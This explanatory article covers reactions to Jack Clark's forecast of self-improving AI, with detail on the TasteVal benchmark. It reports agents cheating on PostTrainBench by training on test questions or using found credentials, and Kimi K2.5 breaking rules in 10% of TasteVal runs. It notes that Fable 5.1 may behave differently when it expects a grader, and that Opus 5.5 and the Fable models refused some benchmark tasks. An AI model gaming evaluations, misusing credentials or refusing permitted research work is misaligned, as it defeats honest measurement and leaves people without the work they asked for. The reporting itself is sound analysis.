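# Press and expert reactions to Jack Clark's October 2026 forecast of self-improving AI by 2027

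## Clark's forecast of May 2026

On 12 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI systems to become able to build their own successors. He had previously forecast 2028. The new forecast appeared in *Import AI 476* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, at the end of a short item on TasteVal, a new test of how well AI models design and interpret experiments. It drew comment partly because Clark's own company is trying to build such systems and was then about five weeks away from selling its shares to the public.

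Clark came to AI as a reporter. According to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, he took a degree in English literature and creative writing, then covered technology for The Register and, from 2014, for Bloomberg. While at Bloomberg he spent two years printing out AI papers and charting their results, and noticed that fields with little in common were improving along similar exponential curves. The forecast of May 2026 uses much the same method. In 2016 he left journalism for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, where he became policy director. That same year he started Import AI, which summarises new research and comments on it. In December 2020 he and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He now heads The Anthropic Institute, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as part research arm and part early-warning system.

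Clark's financial interest is large. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to the company's share-sale filing, cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By the day of the sale, 19 November, CBS News gave a higher figure in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but Kanchwala noted in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* that the pledges are not binding. After reading the filing closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that AI which improves itself is the core of Anthropic's business plan. So Clark is forecasting the success of something his company means to do, and he stands to gain if investors believe him. He acknowledged his double role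 in *Import AI 477* (2026), where he called himself both a narrator of AI progress and an agent behind it, and wrote of "my own culpability".

### What he forecast

Clark first made the forecast he revised in October in *Import AI 455* (2026), an essay of 4 May. It concerned "no-human-involved AI R&D", by which he meant "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human involvement and each generation can build the next. Clark uses that term too, although his wording in May strictly covers only the first step, in which one model produces one successor. A few days later, he told Axios more simply that a person would be able to tell the system "Make a better version of yourself", and it would go off and do so.

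AI already speeds up human researchers, but this is much weaker than RSI. *When AI builds itself* gives the example of Anthropic's engineers, who on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A laboratory could become ten or a hundred times faster in this way and still not have RSI if its work stalled without people. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. The company says that it has not reached that point and that RSI is not inevitable.

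Clark stated his main probability twice. Near the top of the essay he wrote of "a likely chance (60%+)" by the end of 2028, and near the end he wrote of "a ~60% chance". His description of the event also changed slightly, from a system that "could plausibly" train its successor to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, that "is able to" do so, which is a stricter condition. He was more tentative about 2027, writing, "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%." He did not expect the event in 2026, but thought someone might show a proof of concept with a smaller model within a year or two.

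Numbers like these spread a forecast over several years, which is easy to lose in a headline. If the 30% covers everything up to the end of 2027, then roughly another 30% falls within 2028, and the remaining 40% covers every later year and the possibility that it never happens. The years 2027 and 2028 are then about equally likely, so a small change of mind would be enough to reverse their order. The running total passes one half only in 2028 (around the end of August, if the probability is even across that year), and in that sense 2028 was his date. An arrival in 2027 would still have fitted Clark's figures, and an uneventful 2028 would have counted against them without refuting them. He said that in that case he would conclude that the current way of building AI has some fundamental deficiency, which people would have to invent their way around.

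### The evidence and the question it left open

Clark relied mainly on public benchmarks. He warned that each has its own flaws and that he put his weight on the trend across all of them. These were the main ones:

- SWE-Bench measures whether a model can fix real problems reported in software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
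- The time horizon published by METR, an independent evaluator, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.
- CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from the paper's own code, and the best score on its hardest tasks went from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
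- MLE-Bench sets models 75 past contests in building machine-learning systems, on which the top result climbed from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months.
- An in-house Anthropic test asks a model to speed up the training code of a small language model, and the average gain grew from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, where a human researcher would need four to eight hours to manage fourfold.
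- PostTrainBench asks a model to take small open models and train them further, and the best systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human teams had made.

PostTrainBench comes closest to the event Clark was forecasting, and the models trailed people most clearly on it. The other benchmarks mostly test engineering. In every case, the model is given the problem, and a script or an answer key can mark the result. Clark more or less accepted this, concluding that AI can now automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering", but that how much of AI research it can automate "is not yet clear".

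Clark left the gap between those two statements open, asking whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He leaned towards Lego. In his account, a new idea occasionally changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most of the time, researchers take a system that works, enlarge it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Much of the rest is rerunning old experiments with new settings. If most research is like this, a system without much imagination could still improve itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

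Clark acknowledged that his evidence that AI could be original was weak. Mathematicians had tried a Google Gemini model on around 700 of Paul Erdős's open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. Clark also cited Move 37, the unexpected move by the program AlphaGo that startled Go players in 2016, and conceded that the lack of an equally striking successor in the ten years since weakened his case.

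Clark argued in the essay that AI may not need radical ideas to automate its own development. But he said he did not expect this to happen in 2027 because research needs some "creativity and heterodox insights", which AI had not yet shown in a major way. Creativity therefore affects his timing much more than his argument that recursive self-improvement is feasible. Evidence that models were becoming more creative would bring his date forward, even if nothing else changed.

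### Responses in May

Arun Rao made the fullest objection in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* He put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 below 10%, but thought it possible by 2036. Rao did not dispute that AI was already speeding up AI research, but he argued that Clark's case "proves acceleration more convincingly than recursive self-improvement". Building a frontier model involves writing code, reproducing papers and tuning small models, but it also requires choosing a research direction, dividing up scarce computing power, selecting the training data, working out why a huge training run has failed, and judging whether the evaluations mean anything. Rao thought that much of this depends on tacit knowledge and judgement that no benchmark on Clark's list had tested.

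That objection holds against the evidence Clark offered, but Rao's supporting arguments vary in strength. One was that models still failed badly on harder tests such as ProgramBench, which requires them to write whole programs, including the database SQLite. No model had fully completed a single ProgramBench task. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a Substack essay written shortly afterwards, calls the gap between automating pieces and running the whole pipeline "a fairly strong argument". It considers the appeal to low scores very weak, because new benchmarks keep appearing that defeat every model at first and are solved within a few model generations. CORE-Bench scores support this, having risen from about a fifth to nearly full marks in fifteen months, so a low score in May 2026 is poor evidence of what models will be able to do in 2028.

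Rao's report of cheating on PostTrainBench is harder to dismiss. Some agents had raised their scores by training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already trained, or using credentials they found. Better scores would not resolve this concern, because agents can get them by cheating. Such errors could also build up if each model trains the next. Clark had made a similar point about safety methods, noting that one that is 99.9% accurate in each generation is only about 60% accurate after 500 generations.

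Rao also argued that the need for chips, memory, power and data centres would limit the loop to the pace of construction. That may well be right about how fast AI could improve once it builds itself, but it matters less for Clark's 60%, which concerned whether a system could do the work at all if it had the computers. Clark's "60%+" and Rao's "<10%" probably differ partly because they were estimates of different things. Rao was estimating the chance of a process that runs reliably from end to end without humans, while Clark, at least in his opening sentence, was estimating the chance of a system that could plausibly manage it.

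The Substack essay supports Rao's position by noting that in the demonstrations so far, a very large model improves a very small one. The author was shaken to see an AI agent refine a machine-learning program overnight and beat months of work by hand, but still thought this was far from one frontier model training the next on a vast cluster of chips. The models in PostTrainBench have at most about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards.

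The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported that Herbie Bradley, who writes on automated AI research, expected models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not to show "research taste and creativity" or build a coherent long-term research agenda. Bradley accepted nearly all of Clark's evidence and disputed only the conclusion Clark drew from it. This objection is narrower than Rao's and easier to test.

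Others questioned Clark's motive. Axios called the institute's new research agenda, published the same week on the same subject, "a positioning play" by a company that has made responsibility its brand, but added that this did not make the admission less real. Clark replied that the motivation had always been to "tell the whole story", including both benefits and risks. A reader commenting under Rao's post said more bluntly that Clark had to keep repeating that RSI was imminent because Anthropic's share sale depended on persuading investors of it. Anthropic does have an interest in the forecast, which is a good reason to check Clark's claims, but this does not settle whether they are true. Most of his figures came from public sources that outsiders can look up. The exception is the in-house speed test, in which Anthropic reported on its own models.

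Another reader commenting on the same post asked for a definition of RSI that someone could check, an issue neither Clark nor Rao had addressed. If RSI means beating the human score on PostTrainBench, it might well happen by 2028. If it means that some parts of AI research go ten times faster, it has probably happened already. If it means that one Claude model could create a better one unaided, nobody would find out, because Anthropic would never run the experiment. Clark's phrase "could plausibly" makes the forecast even harder to check, because a system might have the ability for months without anyone using it. He also named no test that would show that the forecast had come true.

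Clark seems not to have answered these critics directly. The closest he came was two issues later, in *Import AI 457*, when he described an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, which had set two AI coding agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record. They were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they had trouble producing new ideas and needed fresh human records to build on. Clark took this as support for his suspicion that much of AI research, perhaps most of it, is basic engineering that current systems can already do. He still held that the models had yet to show the kind of creative insight that would move the field forward significantly, and that how long this would last was "an open question".

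## What the TasteVal benchmark measured

Herbie Bradley had predicted in May that models would not show research taste, and no benchmark on Clark's list tested for it. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into three abilities: choosing problems worth working on, designing experiments, and interpreting the results. Their benchmark tests the last two, which together they call experimental taste. It does not test the choice of problem, because every model starts from a problem someone else has picked.

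Both authors work at P-Zero Research and used to build evaluations at OpenAI. Sherburn studied mathematics and computer science at Imperial College London before joining OpenAI, according to *Dane Sherburn*, a profile by MATS, the AI safety training programme he attended in 2022. At OpenAI, he and Oliver Jaffe worked on two earlier benchmarks, PaperBench and MLE-bench, the second of which was on Clark's list. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents up to 24 hours for each machine-learning contest, and many runs ended without a valid entry. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) required agents to reproduce 20 recent research papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctorates in the field scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

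A low score on either test could mean that a model chose poor experiments or that it could not get its code to run, and TasteVal separates these two causes.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work. Three members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, helped design the evaluation. The group's published forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how fast research taste improves, so it already had a use for the result. Bradley and others commented on a draft.

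### One run, step by step

In the example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, the model chooses the training text for a small language model with about 33.5 million parameters. It may select 500 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a pool of about five billion, drawn from raw web pages in nine languages. Much of the pool is navigation menus, cookie notices and spam. The small model's training script is fixed apart from a few settings. The score is the small model's average error, after training, in predicting clean text it has not seen. Each language counts equally, so Zulu matters as much as Mandarin, although the pool holds 12 million tokens of Zulu and 1.47 billion of Mandarin.

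The model under test plays the Researcher, which begins by describing an experiment in ordinary prose. In the published example, the first experiment gives each language about 55.5 million tokens, repeats the Zulu and Basque text to reach that amount, filters nothing and leaves all settings at their defaults. This is a sensible start because it gives the Researcher a naive baseline to compare later selections with.

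Another model, the experiment monitor, checks the description. It sends back descriptions that contain low-level programming instructions or are so vague that they leave the research decisions to someone else. Descriptions that pass go to the Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Coder writes the program and runs it on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI. It must follow the description exactly, and if something important is missing, it marks the experiment as failed instead of guessing.

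During training, the Researcher can watch the error curves, search the web, ask a go-between model called the Liaison about progress, or cancel the run. Afterwards, the Coder scores the result on a validation set and a test set, but the Researcher sees only the validation score. The Researcher also gets a report of what happened, which another monitor checks for test scores and advice about what to try next. The Researcher then interprets the report and describes the next experiment.

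This loop repeats, one experiment at a time, until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed on the clock. Chip time counts only while the chip is working, so time the Researcher spends thinking between experiments counts only toward the 120-hour limit. Nearly every run ends when the chip time runs out; only 1.3% of model runs and no human runs reached the clock limit. The Researcher may not stop early. It can mark one submission as its official entry, which is then scored on the hidden test. If it marks none, the submission with the best validation score is used.

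Separating the Researcher from the Coder could put models at a disadvantage, because in ordinary work the same model would write the code and see everything that went wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. It scored 0.80 on their main measure, against 0.84 with the jobs split. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the split seems to have done little harm, at least for that model. Using a single agent halved the cost of running the models, although that agent was slightly more prone to chase random fluctuations in the validation score.

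Rao pointed out in May that agents on PostTrainBench sometimes raised their scores by cheating. TasteVal makes this harder by hiding the test data from the Researcher and disqualifying entries that break the rules. Kimi K2.5 cheated most often, in 10% of its runs, while the four best models never cheated at their highest reasoning setting. Those models may have behaved well partly because they expected somebody to check. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed 16 runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In about half of them, the model discussed a "grader" or "verifier", and it tended to follow the stricter reading of unclear rules. They found no such remarks in 16 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

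### The tasks and the experts

TasteVal has eight tasks, all in AI research and development. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them and checked each in three rounds. They reviewed the written specification, then looked at trial runs by AI agents for faults in the scoring, and finally had a person try to break the task before solving it properly. They revised or discarded any task that failed. They do not release the tasks, so that companies cannot train new models on them, even by accident. This also means outsiders cannot rerun the benchmark or judge whether the eight problems are a fair sample.

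TasteVal compared the models with 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same limits on chip-hours and clock time as the models and directed the same Coder, which was not told whether a person or a model had written its instructions. The best expert attempt on each task became the expert baseline. That baseline is harder to beat than the average expert, but it is the best of about three attempts, since the 24 experts were spread over eight tasks. The experts' results varied widely, so a fourth or fifth attempt might well have raised the baseline on some tasks.

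In the baseline attempts, experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, roughly twice as many as the leading models. The monitor rejected about 5.6 of these, compared with 0.5 for the best model, mostly because the descriptions left too much out. The rejections probably frustrated the experts. But they used no chip-hours and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not see them as clear evidence that the set-up held people back. Every expert also asked the Liaison questions, a median of 28 per run, while the models asked it nothing in almost a third of their runs.

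### Two ways to score a model

The main measure is the compute multiplier. It compares how much chip time the expert baseline and the model need to reach the same score:

*compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach the score ÷ model's chip-hours to reach the score*

The score used is the best one that both the model and the expert reached. If the model finishes behind the expert, this is the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert baseline needed only about 7% of o1's budget, or just under three chip-hours, to match o1's final score after 40.

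When a model is compared directly with an expert and finishes ahead, its multiplier is based on how long each took to reach the expert's best score. Suppose the expert reached that score at the end of the 40 chip-hours. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 would have reached it in 40 ÷ 2.3, or about 17 chip-hours. Any improvement in the remaining 23 chip-hours would not raise its multiplier, because the expert never reached those higher scores and there is no expert time to compare with. A model that barely beats the expert can therefore get the same multiplier as one that finishes far ahead.

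Jaffe and Sherburn partly get around this by using a chain of baselines. They measure early models against GPT-4, those from the middle period against the experts, and the newest against Opus 5.0. They convert all the results to the expert scale using models that can be compared with two neighbouring baselines. A lead over the experts can therefore count indirectly, but only up to the level of Opus 5.0's best runs. The figures for the newest models are also less direct than they look, because the conversion between two baselines can differ up to ninefold from task to task. When they instead measured every model directly against the experts, the recent trend hardly changed.

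The performance multiplier compares only final results, not speed. A naive solution scores 0 and the expert's best scores 1, so a model that beats the expert scores above 1. For example, if the naive error were 4.0 and the expert had cut it to 3.0, a model that cut it to 2.9 would score 1.1.

The performance multiplier and the compute multiplier can rank systems differently. One variant of Opus 5.0 had to keep generating text between experiments instead of waiting for results. It had the best final results of any system tested, with a performance multiplier of 1.29 against 1.14 for Opus 5.5, but its compute multiplier was slightly lower, at 2.11 against 2.30. The differences are within the margins of error.

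### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn report on 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and their charts use six runs per model on each task. The table shows some of these models, each at the reasoning setting used for the main comparison.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
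| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Expert baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Four models have a higher compute multiplier than the expert baseline, but Opus 5.5 is the only one whose whole confidence interval lies above 1. That interval is still wide, from slightly above 1 to more than 4, mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. A different set of eight tasks could therefore have given quite a different average.

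Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one of the eight tasks, as did Fable 5.1. The per-run averages reported for Opus 5.5 are consistent with 42 runs, six on each of seven tasks, rather than the 48 needed for all eight. Its 2.30 therefore seems to be based on seven tasks. Results varied so much between tasks that the missing one could have noticeably raised or lowered that figure. The paper leaves out Fable 5.0 because it refused so often.

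The models were much cheaper than the experts. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time at $2.50 an hour, while an average expert run cost $9,123. Chip time accounts for about $100 of each figure. Most of the difference is the experts' pay, which comes to about $8,000 for a median of 67 hours at the $119 an hour used in the calculation.

Clark later cited the result on the speed of improvement. A constant growth rate fits the compute multipliers poorly, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the rate had changed, without choosing a date in advance. The best fit put the change at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier had doubled every 14.0 months until then, and has since doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Doubling every 3.0 months means sixteenfold growth in a year, and the interval implies a range from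 about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

As a rough check, scores in the table rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, which is about an eightfold increase, or three doublings, in less than ten months.

The TasteVal paper treats this trend as more reliable than any particular model's score. That is reasonable because the models largely share the same errors. If the tasks happen to suit AI, every model scores higher, which raises the whole line without making it much steeper. The estimate also stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation of the method. The evidence for a break is somewhat more fragile. Dropping the two newest models weakened it most, though a break still appeared in 82% of simulations. The date of the break is also uncertain, since 11 December was the best fit in only about half of the simulations. The older trend, against which the speed-up is measured,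 has an interval of 6.6 to 54 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn found from the transcripts that newer models make better use of a long run. In 43% of Fable 5.1's runs, the chosen entry was still improving after 30 chip-hours, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 tended to find one workable solution and then tweak its settings.

Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. The best models beat the expert baseline despite these weaknesses in interpreting results, which is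 half of what TasteVal is supposed to measure.

A separate test measured how well models can predict an experiment's outcome, since researchers can skip an experiment if they can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to forecast each score from the experiment's description and the results before it. They compared the models' errors with the error from assuming the score would not change, and with the unavoidable error from chance variation in training and scoring. Models had closed about half the gap between these two errors. Progress has been gradual, so this skill was probably not the main thing that sped up in December 2025. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

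### Why one measure accelerated and the other did not

The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months), with no significant change of pace. The compute multiplier doubles every three months, and the two rates at first seem hard to reconcile because both come from the same runs.

Much of the difference comes from the arithmetic. Research of this kind usually brings quick gains at first and slow ones later. Suppose an expert gets nine tenths of the way to the final result in 10 chip-hours and takes another 30 to finish. A model that takes 40 chip-hours to get nine tenths of the way has a compute multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. If its successor matches the expert's final result in 40 chip-hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 40, or 1.0. The multiplier has quadrupled, although the final result is only about a ninth better. Near the expert's level,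 where most of the 2026 models are, a small gain in quality can therefore produce a large gain in measured efficiency.

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose about 60%, from 0.70 to 1.14. The performance gain is close to what the older, slower trend would have produced in the same time.

Together, the two trends suggest that the number of chip-hours models need to reach results a good researcher could reach in a week or two is falling quickly, while their ability to reach better results is growing more slowly. The faster trend is very valuable to a company whose research is held back mainly by a shortage of chips, because the company can do more with the chips it has. If progress depends on results that no expert has yet found, the slower trend is the better guide. The creative insight that Clark had found missing in May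 fits better with the slower trend, and the authors' own check found no newly invented component in any of the models' entries.

The lack of a break in the performance multiplier is weak evidence, though. The most likely date for a break was again 11 December 2025, and the probability of so large a change occurring by chance was 12%, which is too high to claim a break but not high enough to dismiss one. Some of the tasks may also have a natural limit. For instance, the error in predicting text cannot fall to zero however good the training data is, so the final score on such a task cannot keep doubling even if the Researcher keeps improving.

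### Reasons the figures may be too high or too low

Jaffe and Sherburn separate errors in the level of the compute multiplier from errors in its growth. Either estimate could be wrong while the other is right. For example, Opus 5.5 could be well short of expert level in real AI research even if the three-month doubling time held.

The 2.30 multiplier may be too high because the tasks are tidier than real AI research, and this is probably the most serious reason to doubt it. Each task needs only one chip, whereas leading companies run experiments on thousands. Each has a clear, reliable score, usually available within ten minutes, and none requires working with other researchers in real time. When the authors hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. They also rated the tasks on METR's 16-point messiness scale. The average was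 7.5, about twice that of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons, but they point out that they did the rating themselves and that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important.

On the other hand, the authors made little effort to get the best out of the models. Opus 5.0's scores show how much this matters: 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. More thinking took the model from clearly below the expert baseline to somewhat above it, and the variant that had to keep thinking between experiments did better still. A newer Coder might also have helped.

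The low price of a model run could also raise the compute multiplier, though nobody knows by how much. For the cost of one expert attempt, a laboratory could pay for about 30 runs of Opus 5.5. Doing all of them and keeping the best would use 30 times as many chip-hours, which defeats the purpose if chips are the scarce resource. Spending the money on more thinking within a single run would avoid that problem.

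The most obvious reason for caution about the growth rate is that the benchmark doesn't measure how well models choose problems. If that ability is improving more slowly than their skill at experiments, research taste as a whole is growing more slowly than the TasteVal trend. The paper has no data on this. According to the paper, models have also improved mainly through what it calls shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. Those gains may run out, and if further progress needs new ideas, the doubling time could lengthen.

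Growth may be faster than measured for two other reasons. TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, while companies run many in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn think it likely that models are improving faster at directing parallel work, though they have not measured this. They also suspect that companies have not yet trained models specifically for experimental taste, so the improvement so far may come from models becoming more capable in general. If so, deliberate training could speed it up. Such training could also produce models that are good at tasks like TasteVal's but little better at research. Keeping the tasks secret makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

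## Researchers' dispute over whether TasteVal measures research taste

Several machine-learning researchers objected to TasteVal's use of the word "taste". On 6 October 2026 David Pfau, known for FermiNet, a neural network that calculates how electrons behave in molecules, objected angrily to the benchmark's definition of it. Andreas Kirsch, whose Oxford doctorate was on how a model should choose the data it learns from next, joked about the definition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who studies what goes wrong when AI systems pursue a badly chosen objective, made the more specific criticism that the test measures how well models optimise a metric.

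Neil Chowdhury was much more impressed, and called TasteVal's chart the most important since METR's time horizons chart. He wrote MLE-bench with both of TasteVal's authors, so he is not a neutral judge, but there is a good case for his view. METR's chart gave forecasters a measured trend to extend. They had no such trend for research taste and, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, had to rely on expert judgement. A chart that replaces that judgement with a measurement can be important even if its label is too broad, so Chowdhury and Hadfield-Menell could both be right.

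### The metric-optimisation objection

Hadfield-Menell's objection is roughly that research taste includes judging what is worth pursuing when there is no score to go by. TasteVal supplies the problem and shows the model its validation score after each successful experiment, so the model can do well by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score. On this argument, that skill is useful but narrower than taste, and a researcher who had it could still spend years on questions that don't matter.

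Jaffe and Sherburn accept the first two steps. Their definition of research taste includes picking problems, and they chose tasks with a continuous, reliable score because they could not otherwise have compared models with experts so precisely. The paper's title appropriately refers only to "experimental research taste".

TasteVal's way of quantifying taste is harder to defend as a use of the word. Under its scoring, a model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has twice the experimental taste. Most scientists would say that a colleague who reached the same result twice as fast was more efficient, not that they had twice the taste, and efficiency is what the compute multiplier measures.

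Readers can also easily overlook the qualifier "experimental." In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) took the benchmark to show that AI's ability to "self-direct research" had doubled every three months. But the models in TasteVal directed themselves only after someone had told them what to work on and how to measure success.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a post by frmsaul on the forum LessWrong, makes a friendlier version of Hadfield-Menell's point. It links to TasteVal as one of several benchmarks for "number-go-up tasks", meaning problems with a numerical result that anyone can check. Its author wants more such benchmarks for AI safety, because handing these tasks to AI would free people for other work, including deciding which numbers are worth raising.

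The last step of the objection is the weakest. Every model in TasteVal got the same kind of feedback and worked through the same Coder, so the visible score cannot explain why some did so much better than others. Forty chip-hours allow only a few dozen experiments. A model that chose them badly would waste most of the time, and choosing them well takes some judgement about what is likely to work. Much of AI research also consists of reducing an error figure that somebody else has chosen, as Clark argued in May when he compared the field to building with Lego. So optimising a metric and exercising taste overlap, and it matters what kind of choices the models made.

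### How original the entries were

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the entries into four classes by how much in them was new. The examples here are illustrations based on their published task, in which the Researcher selects text for training a small language model:

- **Tuned** entries follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings, for example by trying several learning rates with a standard text filter.
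- **Composed** entries combine published components in a way that nobody has published, for example by joining one paper's text filter to another paper's rule for balancing languages.
- **Modified** entries change the structure of at least one borrowed component, for example by rebuilding the filter so that it judges a page line by line.
- **Invented** entries contain at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

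Anthropic's Fable 5.0, which could search the web for earlier work, did the labelling. It labelled 540 entries, 30 from each of 18 models, spread evenly over weak, middling and strong runs, and classed none as Invented. The authors then had about 1,600 more experiments from the best tenth of runs labelled, including failed and rejected ones, in case a model had tried something new and given it up. None of these was classed as Invented either.

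Entries still varied below that level. Most from runs with a compute multiplier under 0.5 were Tuned, while most from better runs were Composed. No model before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified entry in 30. Stronger results therefore tended to involve more than finer adjustments to settings, although they still came from known parts.

The experts' results weaken this apparent support for Hadfield-Menell. Their entries were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, and none were Invented. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so they were presumably capable of original work, but they may have had little reason to attempt it. Each had a single chip for a limited time, and had first been paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours, which probably encouraged them to combine published methods.

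The human sample is small. The percentages exactly fit 25 entries split into groups of five, eighteen and two. Even if one expert entry in ten were inventive, a sample of 25 would contain none about 7% of the time. Neither people nor models invented anything on this test, so it cannot show that models are less inventive than people. But a model can evidently beat good researchers on problems like these without inventing anything, which is a reason not to read the compute multiplier as a measure of originality.

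### When models could not see the score

Removing the score is a better test of the objection. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher had no validation data, validation scores or scoring program. It was told that its entry would be scored, but not how. Two models attempted these versions, six times per task.

| Model | Compute multiplier with the score visible (95% confidence interval) | Compute multiplier with the score hidden (95% confidence interval) |
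|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) |

With the score hidden, Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its efficiency multiplier and Opus 4.5 kept 40%. Neither drop is statistically significant. Because there were only four tasks, the interval for Opus 5.0 is wide, from 19% to 104%, so hiding the score may have reduced its multiplier by about four fifths or not at all.

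The experts saw their scores throughout and would probably have done worse without them. Opus 5.0's hidden-score result therefore also doesn't show that it is half as good as an expert when neither has a score to follow. The paper treats the hidden-score figures as a lower bound on how the models compare with people under equal conditions.

The gap between the two models is the best evidence against the simplest form of Hadfield-Menell's objection. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about nine and a half times as efficient with it hidden. If the newer model had improved only at raising a visible score, most of its lead should have disappeared when the score was hidden. The intervals are wide, so a moderate change in the lead can't be ruled out.

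Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but in different ways. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting tests were often poor predictors of the real score. Finding a good stand-in for an unstated goal takes judgement, and researchers do this when they have no ready-made measure of progress.

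Doing well on TasteVal is still some way from choosing a problem. TasteVal avoids making the rewritten instructions too vague, because luck would then decide the results. The model always has a right measure to guess, which a scientist deciding what to spend the next year on does not.

The models' habit of mistaking chance variation for progress also supports Hadfield-Menell's position. This carelessness does little harm when scores are fast and reliable, because the next experiment will soon expose a mistake. It would do more harm in research where results are noisy and take weeks to arrive. But part of the carelessness may come from how the models were run. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, as a careful experimenter would. Its efficiency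 rose by an estimated 38% over its ordinary setting, at 53% higher cost, but the uncertainty interval includes zero improvement.

### Judging proposals: TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problem. The benchmark, which Anthropic released on 28 August, measures whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the model has to judge from the plan alone. Such research is also hard to score, because nobody can tell whether a project meant to reduce the risks of future AI systems worked simply by running it.

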